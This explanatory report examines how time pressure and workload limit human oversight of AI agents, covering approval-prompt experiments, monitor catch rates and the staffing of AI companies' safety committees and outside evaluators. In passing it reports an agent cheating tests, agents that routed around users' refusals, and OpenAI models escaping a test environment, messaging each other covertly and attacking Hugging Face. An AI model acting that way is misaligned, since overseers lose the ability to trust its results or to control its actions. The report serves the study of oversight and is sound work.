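| Refuse unless the reviewer finds proof of merit | 45 | 30 | Wrongful refusals rise from 15 to 30 |

Giving reviewers less time leads to more approvals if they must justify rejections, but fewer if they must justify approvals. US patent law follows the first rule, so an examiner who cannot state a reason for rejection has to grant the patent.

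The amount of work each answer takes also matters. Frakes and Wasserman note that granting a patent requires almost no written justification, while a vague rejection invites a reply that takes up more of the examiner's time later. Huang quotes Judge Ruggero Aldisert's warning that upholding a ruling can be tempting because reversing it takes a long, researched opinion. If the trial court rejected someone's claim, the easier answer for appeal judges can therefore be to reject it again.

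The Board of Immigration Appeals may be an example of hurried reviewers leaning towards refusal. After its members gained the power to uphold decisions alone and without giving reasons, more of their decisions upheld deportation, and over half were unexplained summary orders. Speed may not have been the only cause, since the change came a few months after the September 11 attacks, when officials may have wanted a tougher policy.

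A rule that favours refusal does not guarantee that reviewers will be cautious. US law requires drug makers to show that a drug is safe and effective, yet Carpenter's team found more safety problems among drugs approved near a deadline. If they are right, pressure to decide on time may lead reviewers to accept weaker evidence. But the team studied only approved drugs, so its data do not show whether deadlines made approval more likely.

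Wrongful refusals are also harder to find than wrongful approvals. An unsafe drug harms patients and a bad loan eventually defaults, but a good drug that never reaches the market leaves little trace. None of these studies measured how many good applications hurried reviewers rejected, so the evidence of a lean towards approval partly reflects what researchers can count.

The effect of too little review time on an AI release depends largely on what happens if the review period ends without an answer. Too little time favours release if the company launches the model unless its reviewers have demonstrated a danger. It should favour delay if the company needs the reviewers' approval and they can withhold it without being overruled. Defaults have a similar effect on staff who check individual outputs. A long queue will probably push them towards accepting outputs if accepting takes one click and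 rejecting requires a written explanation. If software has already blocked an action and a person has to justify releasing it, a long queue will probably leave a larger number of harmless actions blocked.

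## Experiments and field studies of people checking AI systems

A US patent examiner finishes about two applications a week, while a developer supervising an AI coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of commands a day, nearly all of them harmless. Such work is hard because the overseer has little time for each decision and also has to stay alert for rare errors.

### Automation bias, vigilance and rare errors

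Psychologists described these difficulties long before AI agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A radiologist may agree with a wrong diagnosis because the software suggested it, or overlook a tumour because the software marked nothing. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something, declines the longer a person watches. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, even if each one is just as visible.

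Better AI can make these problems worse, because overseers have fewer errors to find and more reason to trust the output. Suppose 20 of every 100 outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches 18 of them, missing 2. If the AI improves until only one output in 100 is wrong, and the reviewer then catches just half of the errors, the number missed falls to 0.5 per 100 outputs. The system as a whole is safer, but the reviewer contributes much less to its safety, catching 0.5 errors per 100 outputs instead of 18.

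Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, summarise earlier research showing that this complacency is strongest when the overseer has other tasks and when the machine's reliability is constant. They also describe the opposite problem, alert fatigue, in which so many alarms are false that people stop believing them. In a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said that 83% were false. If the teams skipped alerts at random, they would have missed about 500 real ones a day.

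### A dangerous command among routine ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, on how people approve an agent's actions. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

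143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. An automated monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That fall is consistent with declining vigilance, but even fresh testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. If a company's reviewers behaved like these testers, short shifts and regular breaks would at best raise their catch rate to 17%. Individual testers also may not have become less vigilant over time. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compares different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Testers who had completed 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

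Human review would have added little to the automated monitor. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the monitor missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the monitor alone. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise.

The 13.6% figure may understate what a careful developer would catch. The testers were not working on their own code, and they could reasonably have assumed that a mistake in a test environment would do little damage. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product. The catch rate alone does not measure how well the testers distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones, since someone who rejected every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic does not report how many harmless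 commands the testers rejected.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic advised against using the monitor in place of careful human review on important infrastructure.

### Expected error rates and time on task

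An overseer's effort also depends on how many errors they expect. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked AI-drafted briefs, 30% of which contained an error. All 40 reviews included at least one lookup when the instructions gave the true rate. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookups, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs.

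By the experiment's accounting, the misled reviewers saved 21 minutes of checking per brief. Each error that got through took 600 minutes to fix, so they also caused an average of 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes of later work. The reviewers appear to have been language models, which do not get bored, so the experiment isolates the effect of a false expectation. People might respond the same way if their employer exaggerated its AI's accuracy, but the experiment does not test that.

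*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no sign of fatigue in judges who compared two documents at a time and picked the one that seemed human. They chose the document from the control group 45.9% of the time in the first third of a session, 45.7% in the middle third and 46.0% in the last. But their choices were close to an even split, so they had little accuracy to lose. They also had to choose between two documents every time, whereas someone answering permission prompts can keep clicking the same button.

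None of these experiments gave people different time limits for checking the same AI output. Everyone in Faas and colleagues' exam-grading workshops had the same 20 minutes, so the workshops cannot show what extra time would have achieved. Participants preferred to use limited time to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades.

### Where AI saved attention without losing accuracy

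The best evidence that AI can reduce experts' workload without worsening results comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women that compared this practice with AI-supported reading. The software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read those with the highest risk.

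In mammogram screening, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload, according to the medical news site ecancer (2026). If ordinary practice takes two readings per mammogram, that cut leaves an average of about 1.1.

The gain in detection is harder to interpret than the saving in time. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. These figures work out to about 95 cancers found by screening in the AI group for every 74 in the ordinary group, while the number found between screenings fell only from 26 to 23. So most of the additional cancers would not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped many of the women, but some of these cancers might never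 have caused harm.

Several conditions probably made the saving possible, although the trial did not test them separately. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI's score determined only which mammograms got a second reading. The radiologist could judge the image without relying on the software's explanation, because the evidence was in the image. Developers could also check the risk scores against past mammograms where they knew whether the woman had cancer.

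Oversight of AI agents often lacks these conditions. Many companies have no second reviewer to spare, so reducing review means reducing the only human check. A dangerous action may look harmless unless the overseer knows what the agent did earlier. Unlike tumours, which do not change to avoid detection, an agent hijacked by an attacker may take harmful actions that look routine. A risk score would then put those actions in the group that gets the least attention.

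Legal review offers a smaller example. A court can grant a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, so someone has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that cited its evidence raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and saved time. For the most serious type of error, reviewers became 9 points better both at rejecting invalid cases and at accepting valid ones, so the AI did not simply make them stricter. However, the study included few defective cases, and some detailed results depend on only one or two of them.

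The assistant reduced how much the reviewer had to search and left them to judge a specific passage. An overseer who is asked only whether to allow a command gets much less help.

### What developers check and what they skip

In June 2026, Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu described how experienced developers oversee software agents at work in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and twelve worked at Microsoft. Most were heavy users at well-resourced companies, so they probably understood the risks better than most people who use agents.

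They did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because small tasks finished quickly, so it was easier to wait and check the result.

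How closely the developers checked the agents' work depended on what they were building. One, who worked on software that other teams relied on, read and approved every line. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Repeated corrections took a lot of attention because an agent that fixed one mistake might change something else, so the developer had to reread the code.

The developers used four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work:

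| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan in place of its code | The agent may not follow the plan |
| Trust code that passes its tests | The tests may miss the problem, especially if the agent wrote them |
| Skim the code or the agent's summary | A small but serious error is easy to overlook |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | The developer knows least where they rely on it most |

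METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that an agent can pass a test without doing the work. The last shortcut is the clearest example of automation bias. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, but could say only that the lines "looked legit".

Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. That helps if the agents make different mistakes, but their agreement adds little if they tend to make the same ones.

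Checking only the finished product can also make an error's origin hard to find. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The study did not test human overseers, but it suggests that someone reading the full record could often have found a warning. Reading it takes time, though, and the developers had adopted their shortcuts partly to save time.

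Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives a similar account. How closely its participants checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure, they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced the result. Some did not notice at the time that they were checking less, so a company cannot rely on asking its reviewers whether they are still paying attention.

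### How often a person steps in

Many companies have let their agents take only a few steps before a person intervenes. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and focused on 86 systems that companies were already using or piloting. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said it took fewer than five. (The abstract gives the 68% figure for "at most 10" steps, but the main text gives it for "fewer than 10".)

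These answers date from July to October 2025, and the respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events. Agents can now work alone for much longer, so the figures probably overstate how often people step in now. They also don't measure how carefully people check at each stop.

Stopping an agent more often does not necessarily improve oversight. On a 500-step task, an agent that stops every ten steps will interrupt its overseer 50 times, while one that stops every hundred steps will do so five times. Stopping every ten steps gives the overseer more chances to catch a mistake early, but at 50 prompts Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands.

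Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used triage to reduce this burden. An AI model scored the agent's outputs, experts reviewed the ones with low scores, and the teams sampled some of the rest at random. The random sample can reveal errors in outputs that the model scored highly.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how much human review this kind of triage requires. They ran 16 AI systems on 750 questions about medical records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence score, and a person would review every answer below a chosen score. The researchers chose the cutoffs on half of the cases and tested them on the other half. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

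reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewer's success rate

The table shows four of the systems with a reliability target of 76%. The accuracy of accepted answers follows from the paper's other figures.

| System | Accuracy with no review | Share a person reviews | Accuracy of accepted answers | Lowest reviewer success rate that still meets the target |
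|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 78% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 84% | 67.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 83% | 75.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 76% | 85.1% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are only 0.3 points apart in accuracy, but out of 375 test cases, a person would have to review 147 of GPT-5.4's answers and 111 of Claude Sonnet 5's. Claude Sonnet 5 could send fewer answers to a person because its confidence was a better guide to which of them were wrong.

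Readers should not put too much weight on the exact gap. In the other pair, Qwen-3.7-Plus also had more informative confidence scores than MiniMax-M3, but it needed almost twice as much review because the available cutoffs were so far apart that the one it used gave much higher reliability than the target required. Even so, an AI system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human attention it will need.

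The weakest part of the calculation is the reviewers' success rate, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed to be 90% rather than measured. They applied the same rate to the 147th case as to the first, although a longer queue may make reviewers less accurate. The cases that an AI system is unsure about may also be harder than average for people. If the people reviewing GPT-5.4's answers succeeded 80% of the time, the arrangement would narrowly miss its target.

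*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of a US food-aid programme, makes a similar assumption, that people correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. A mix of AI-guided and ordinary review reached its target in 27 jurisdictions with a higher success rate and in 24 with a lower one. One reason for the difference is that a flagged case gets no ordinary review afterwards, so a reviewer's mistake is final.

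Conklin and colleagues criticise triage systems for assuming that a reviewer always has the same capacity. They propose that a submarine's computers should estimate how busy the crew is from the vessel's depth, nearby traffic and recent manoeuvres, and hold back less important alerts when the crew is overloaded. They have not yet tested whether these indicators predict how well people review.

### Why approval rates are hard to interpret

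Anthropic first reported that users of its Claude Code agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, it put the figure at 97% and said that such a high rate suggested many users were clicking through by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot show this. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 2 are dangerous and 28 are harmless but not what the user wants. A careful user who rejects exactly these 30 and a careless user who rejects 30 at random both approve 97%, but the careless user will most likely approve both dangerous requests. Telling the two users apart requires knowing which requests they rejected.

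Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. This may be because they look at plans more carefully, but the same level of care could also produce a higher rejection rate for plans than for individual decisions, because each plan contains many decisions. If users objected to 3% of decisions and rejected any plan with at least one objectionable decision, they would reject about 39% of plans with 16 decisions each.

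The prompts also don't cover everything the agent does. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% covers only the requests that still prompted the user. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it can also come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. For the same reason, a tool should not take a long run of approvals as a sign that the user wants it to stop asking.

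People may also approve requests because they cannot tell what the requests would do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user less than other designs do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain enough, with some reports in both groups. For example, a command to run a setup script can look routine, while the script itself could do almost anything. A user who sees only the command does not have enough information to judge it, and looking at the prompt for longer would not help.

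Rejecting a request does not always stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued another way. The person could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

Experienced users seem to oversee agents differently from new users. Blockchain News reported on an Anthropic study in which new Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have been saving their attention for moments when something looked wrong, or they may have been giving the agent harder tasks, which went wrong more often.

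Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated monitor. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also relies on an AI model's judgment of how serious the harm was.

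### When AI output outruns its overseers

Oversight saturation is the point at which overseers have no attention left for additional output. Suppose a reviewer spends 12 minutes on each of the 40 changes that AI agents produce a day, which fills eight hours. If the agents start producing 80 changes a day, the reviewer can spend six minutes on each, leave half unchecked, or let the backlog grow by 40 a day. A backlog is easy to see, but shorter reviews may go unnoticed, as they could in the courts and the patent office.

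*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists ways that multi-agent systems can fail, including oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene. Agents can pass work to each other in seconds, so errors may spread before a person has read the first message.

Small teams can reach saturation too. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes three teams that used AI assistants for research under a deadline and all reported trouble taking in what the AI produced. The paper calls this a "consumption bottleneck", meaning that the AI produces results faster than the team can evaluate them. About half an hour in, one team decided to design its experiment without AI because it could not have recovered from a mistake at that stage. This was a sensible way to protect scarce attention. These findings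 come from participants' own accounts of a short exercise.

Relieving one overseer can also add to another's work. Anthropic says that among its business customers, people who used the automated monitor submitted about 25% more code changes for review. If their colleagues' reviewing hours stayed the same, each change would get 20% less time. Replacing permission prompts that people checked badly with the monitor could therefore weaken the later review that might have caught what the monitor missed.

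### Catch rates in real work

In both laboratory and field studies, people check some items more carefully than others. They check more carefully when they expect errors or think the stakes are high, and they rely on shortcuts when the work seems routine or time is short. The evidence about fatigue is more limited and comes mainly from Anthropic's testers, whose catch rate was low even at the start.

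None of these studies measured what share of real errors working overseers catch at different workloads. Anthropic measured catch rates, but among paid testers with little at stake. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed working developers, who could not report errors they never noticed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four designs for approval prompts, with 80 volunteers who made 12 decisions each. This is useful for comparing designs, but 12 decisions are too few to represent a working day.

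An AI company could collect the missing data from its own reviewers. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer sees 200 actions a day, a dangerous one comes up about once a week, too rarely to show whether reviewers do worse on busy days than on quiet ones. The company could plant two harmless test cases a day, which would give about 40 results a month for each reviewer. It would need to vary the length of the queue at random and count how many good actions reviewers rejected as well as how many bad ones they caught.

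Planted cases would probably make reviewers look better than they are. *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that artificial errors can overstate how many real errors reviewers detect. Adding two test cases a day would also make dangerous actions about ten times as common as they normally are, and people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. The results would still show how much performance falls as the queue grows, which companies that rely on human review currently have to guess.

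## Seats, hours and staff of those who oversee AI companies

Outsiders can roughly estimate how stretched a listed company's director is by counting the director's other board seats and the hours each is likely to take. In a 2011 survey, the average was 228 hours a year per seat, or a little over four hours a week. AI companies disclose much less about the people who oversee them. Most of the public record consists of appointment notices, agreements with two US states, testimony from a lawsuit, and outside evaluators' accounts of the terms they work under.

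### Limits on directors' seats

By 2016, 74% of S&P 500 companies limited how many other boards their directors could join. Investors also push for limits, often through proxy advisers, firms that recommend how funds should vote at shareholder meetings. The two largest, ISS and Glass Lewis, have for years objected to directors with more than five listed-company seats. They set lower limits for serving executives. ISS, for example, accepts a chief executive with two seats besides the one at their own company.

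At 228 hours a seat, five seats take 1,140 hours a year, or about 28 forty-hour weeks, which a retired person could manage. A chief executive with two outside seats would need 456 hours on top of a full-time job, so even the lower limit is generous. Researchers usually call a director busy at three seats, so a director they count as busy can still be well within the advisers' limits.

### The powers of OpenAI's safety committee

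OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in 2024 with a 90-day review of the company's safety and security processes. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the committee's role after that review. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. It receives regular reports on technical tests and on models already in use, and it approves the company's framework for judging launches. Along with the full board, it can delay a release until the company deals with its concerns. The committee depends on the company for nearly all of its information, a problem it shares with directors who rely on management's summaries.

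In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), on conditions that included these powers. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, describes each condition. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee, which is part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation that controls the company, has a contractual right to approve the company's actions in this area. Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the company's board meetings. The company must also give the Foundation the staff and resources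 it reasonably needs, free of charge.

Outsiders cannot tell what the approval right covers, because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions. Resuming a test after an AI agent misbehaves could be one, or OpenAI could treat it as routine engineering. The scope of the right also determines how much time the committee needs, since reviewing a few major releases a year would take far fewer hours than reviewing a steady stream of internal decisions.

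The committee has used its power to delay releases. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien in November 2025 whether it had, but by May 2026 the court record in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman included his testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee's oversight is more than nominal. It does not show when the delays happened, what they achieved or how closely the members had read the evidence, since they could have requested more information either because they read carefully or because the file they received was incomplete.

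### Its members and their other work

In 2024 OpenAI named four members of the committee: Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman left the committee the same year.

Christiano joined in September 2026. Christiano appears to be keeping the government post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since the OpenAI Foundation's announcement describes the post in the present tense and lists the CAISI matters that Christiano will stay out of. The announcement also names Christiano as the founder of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, but doesn't say whether that role still takes up any time.

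Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so OpenAI appears to have met a condition that Not For Private Gain had listed as outstanding, which required it to name, by late October 2026, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Such directors are more independent of the company and may also have more time for safety, because directors on both boards must also oversee the company's commercial business.

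Neither the Foundation's announcement nor OpenAI's 2024 description states how many hours members work. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, does not mention hours either, but puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to take time from less important work for the committee, but cannot use hours already committed to another employer.

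### Emergencies, standards and staff

Part-time members can keep up with scheduled releases more easily than with an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 took part in the attack.

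OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. The agents had been using an internal message board since May 12. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed testing on July 7. OpenAI took a week after the attack to realise that its own models were responsible.

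A committee that meets every few months could easily miss what happened in the ten days between June 27 and July 7. Nobody has said publicly whether the company told the committee about the warning signs. If it did not, a lack of information held the members back, and twice as many free hours would not have helped. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation, which gives the members another large task.

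The committee also had no ready-made standard for Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025 and left the safeguards for models at the Critical level to a later update. The company said in August 2026 that it would write that update, which was unfinished when it designated Astra as Critical. Without written requirements, an overseer first has to decide what would be safe enough, which takes longer than checking a model against an existing standard and is harder to delegate to staff.

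Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people for its grants programme and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research staff, so his testimony does not show whether the committee has help.

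The agreement under which the company supplies staff to the Foundation is not public, and company employees may be supporting the committee unannounced. Not For Private Gain is also not neutral, since one of its five authors, Nathan Calvin, had told O'Brien in 2025 that the committee's prospects depended partly on whether it could hire staff. But OpenAI could easily answer the criticism by publishing a headcount.

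### The dispute over the preparedness team

The committee depends on the company's own safety staff, who produce most of the evidence it sees. In July 2026, Chen reported that one executive would take charge of both OpenAI's research and safety teams (*OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026). A month later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

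Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the *Financial Times* report and argued that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI replied the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's outlet added the reply to the article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

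The two sides agree that different senior people are now responsible for different risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Giving each risk to a named person reduces the chance that everyone leaves it to someone else, but a problem may span more than one person's area. For example, a model that speeds up AI research and can also break into computer systems may be more dangerous than either specialist's report indicates. Somebody needs time to read both reports together, and in OpenAI's account that person is presumably Jain.

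Neither account gives the number of people who assessed these risks before and after the change, so the total attention these risks receive could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### Anthropic's trustees and government institutes

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's directors, so it mainly influences who runs the company, not individual releases. Choosing directors probably takes fewer hours than judging a model's safeguards, but the trustees still need to learn whether their chosen directors are doing the job.

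When Anthropic announced the first five trustees in 2023, each ran another organisation. Jason Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah and Zach Robinson led charities. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, and left the trust in 2024 to join the US government's AI institute. Within about three years, he had helped oversee Anthropic, worked on the government's model evaluations and joined the committee that oversees OpenAI.

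Government institutes can employ full-time staff to test models, but a headcount does not measure how much time or access those staff get for any one model. The UK AI Security Institute found a problem with the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed the fix. The institute had the expertise to check, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

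The OpenAI Foundation's announcement does not say who will take over Christiano's evaluation work at CAISI or how many evaluators remain there.

Officials who enforce written rules are also limited by what those rules cover. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with a California safety law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Not For Private Gain points out that this document is narrower than the company's Preparedness Framework. It mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to others, and it says only that the company "may" seek outside input. The EU AI Office, which supervises these developers, could thoroughly check OpenAI against this document alone and still learn little about the models OpenAI uses internally. Those models matter to oversight because the Hugging Face attack came from internal tests.

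### How much time an outside evaluation takes

There is an unusually clear record of the effort that went into METR's autumn 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. That comes to about 28 person-weeks, or 1,100 hours. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

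OpenAI's committee has five members if nobody has left since 2024. If each spent 228 hours a year, the average for a director, they would together have 1,140 hours for all of OpenAI's releases and incidents. METR spent about that many hours on a single subject at one company. The committee's actual hours are unknown. Its members do not have to run the tests themselves, but they would spend many of their hours reading the same papers as one another.

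METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. More hours might have narrowed the range, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

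Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose when they depended on redacted evidence.

The work did allow METR to question a specific judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report and seen extensive internal data. Someone with only the public version would have had much less basis for disagreeing.

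### The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments

The table compares METR's work at Anthropic with two of the pilots that OpenAI announced in November 2026.

| Assessment | People | Length | Person-weeks | A limit on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Equal to about 2.5 full-time | 11 weeks | About 28 | No free use of internal systems or unreleased models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | About 104 if all six work full-time | Substantive talks only with approved employees, unless OpenAI is involved |
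| Transluce at OpenAI | Not stated | 6 weeks | Unknown | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |

Apollo's team could have nearly four times as many person-weeks as METR had at Anthropic, but it also has a wide remit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the four claims the team will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If the team divided 104 person-weeks evenly, each claim would get 26, close to what METR spent on its one subject.

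The other pilots differ in purpose as well as size. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers to help them make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire is closer to an adviser than a monitor, so its hours should count less towards independent checking than METR's.

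Critics object more to the evaluators' limited access than to the number of weeks they get. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

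These rules can use up time as well as restrict information. An employee who knows where a problem occurred might direct an evaluator to the right transcript in ten minutes. Without that help, the evaluator might search for days. Von Arx similarly said that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It called for access equivalent to an employee's. The pilot lets Apollo start earlier, during training and internal use, but does not give it the employee-level access it asked for.

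OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to plan a broader assessment for early 2027, and Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI approves or declines. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because he considers the groups credible and the investigations valuable, but he argues that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge of September 12.

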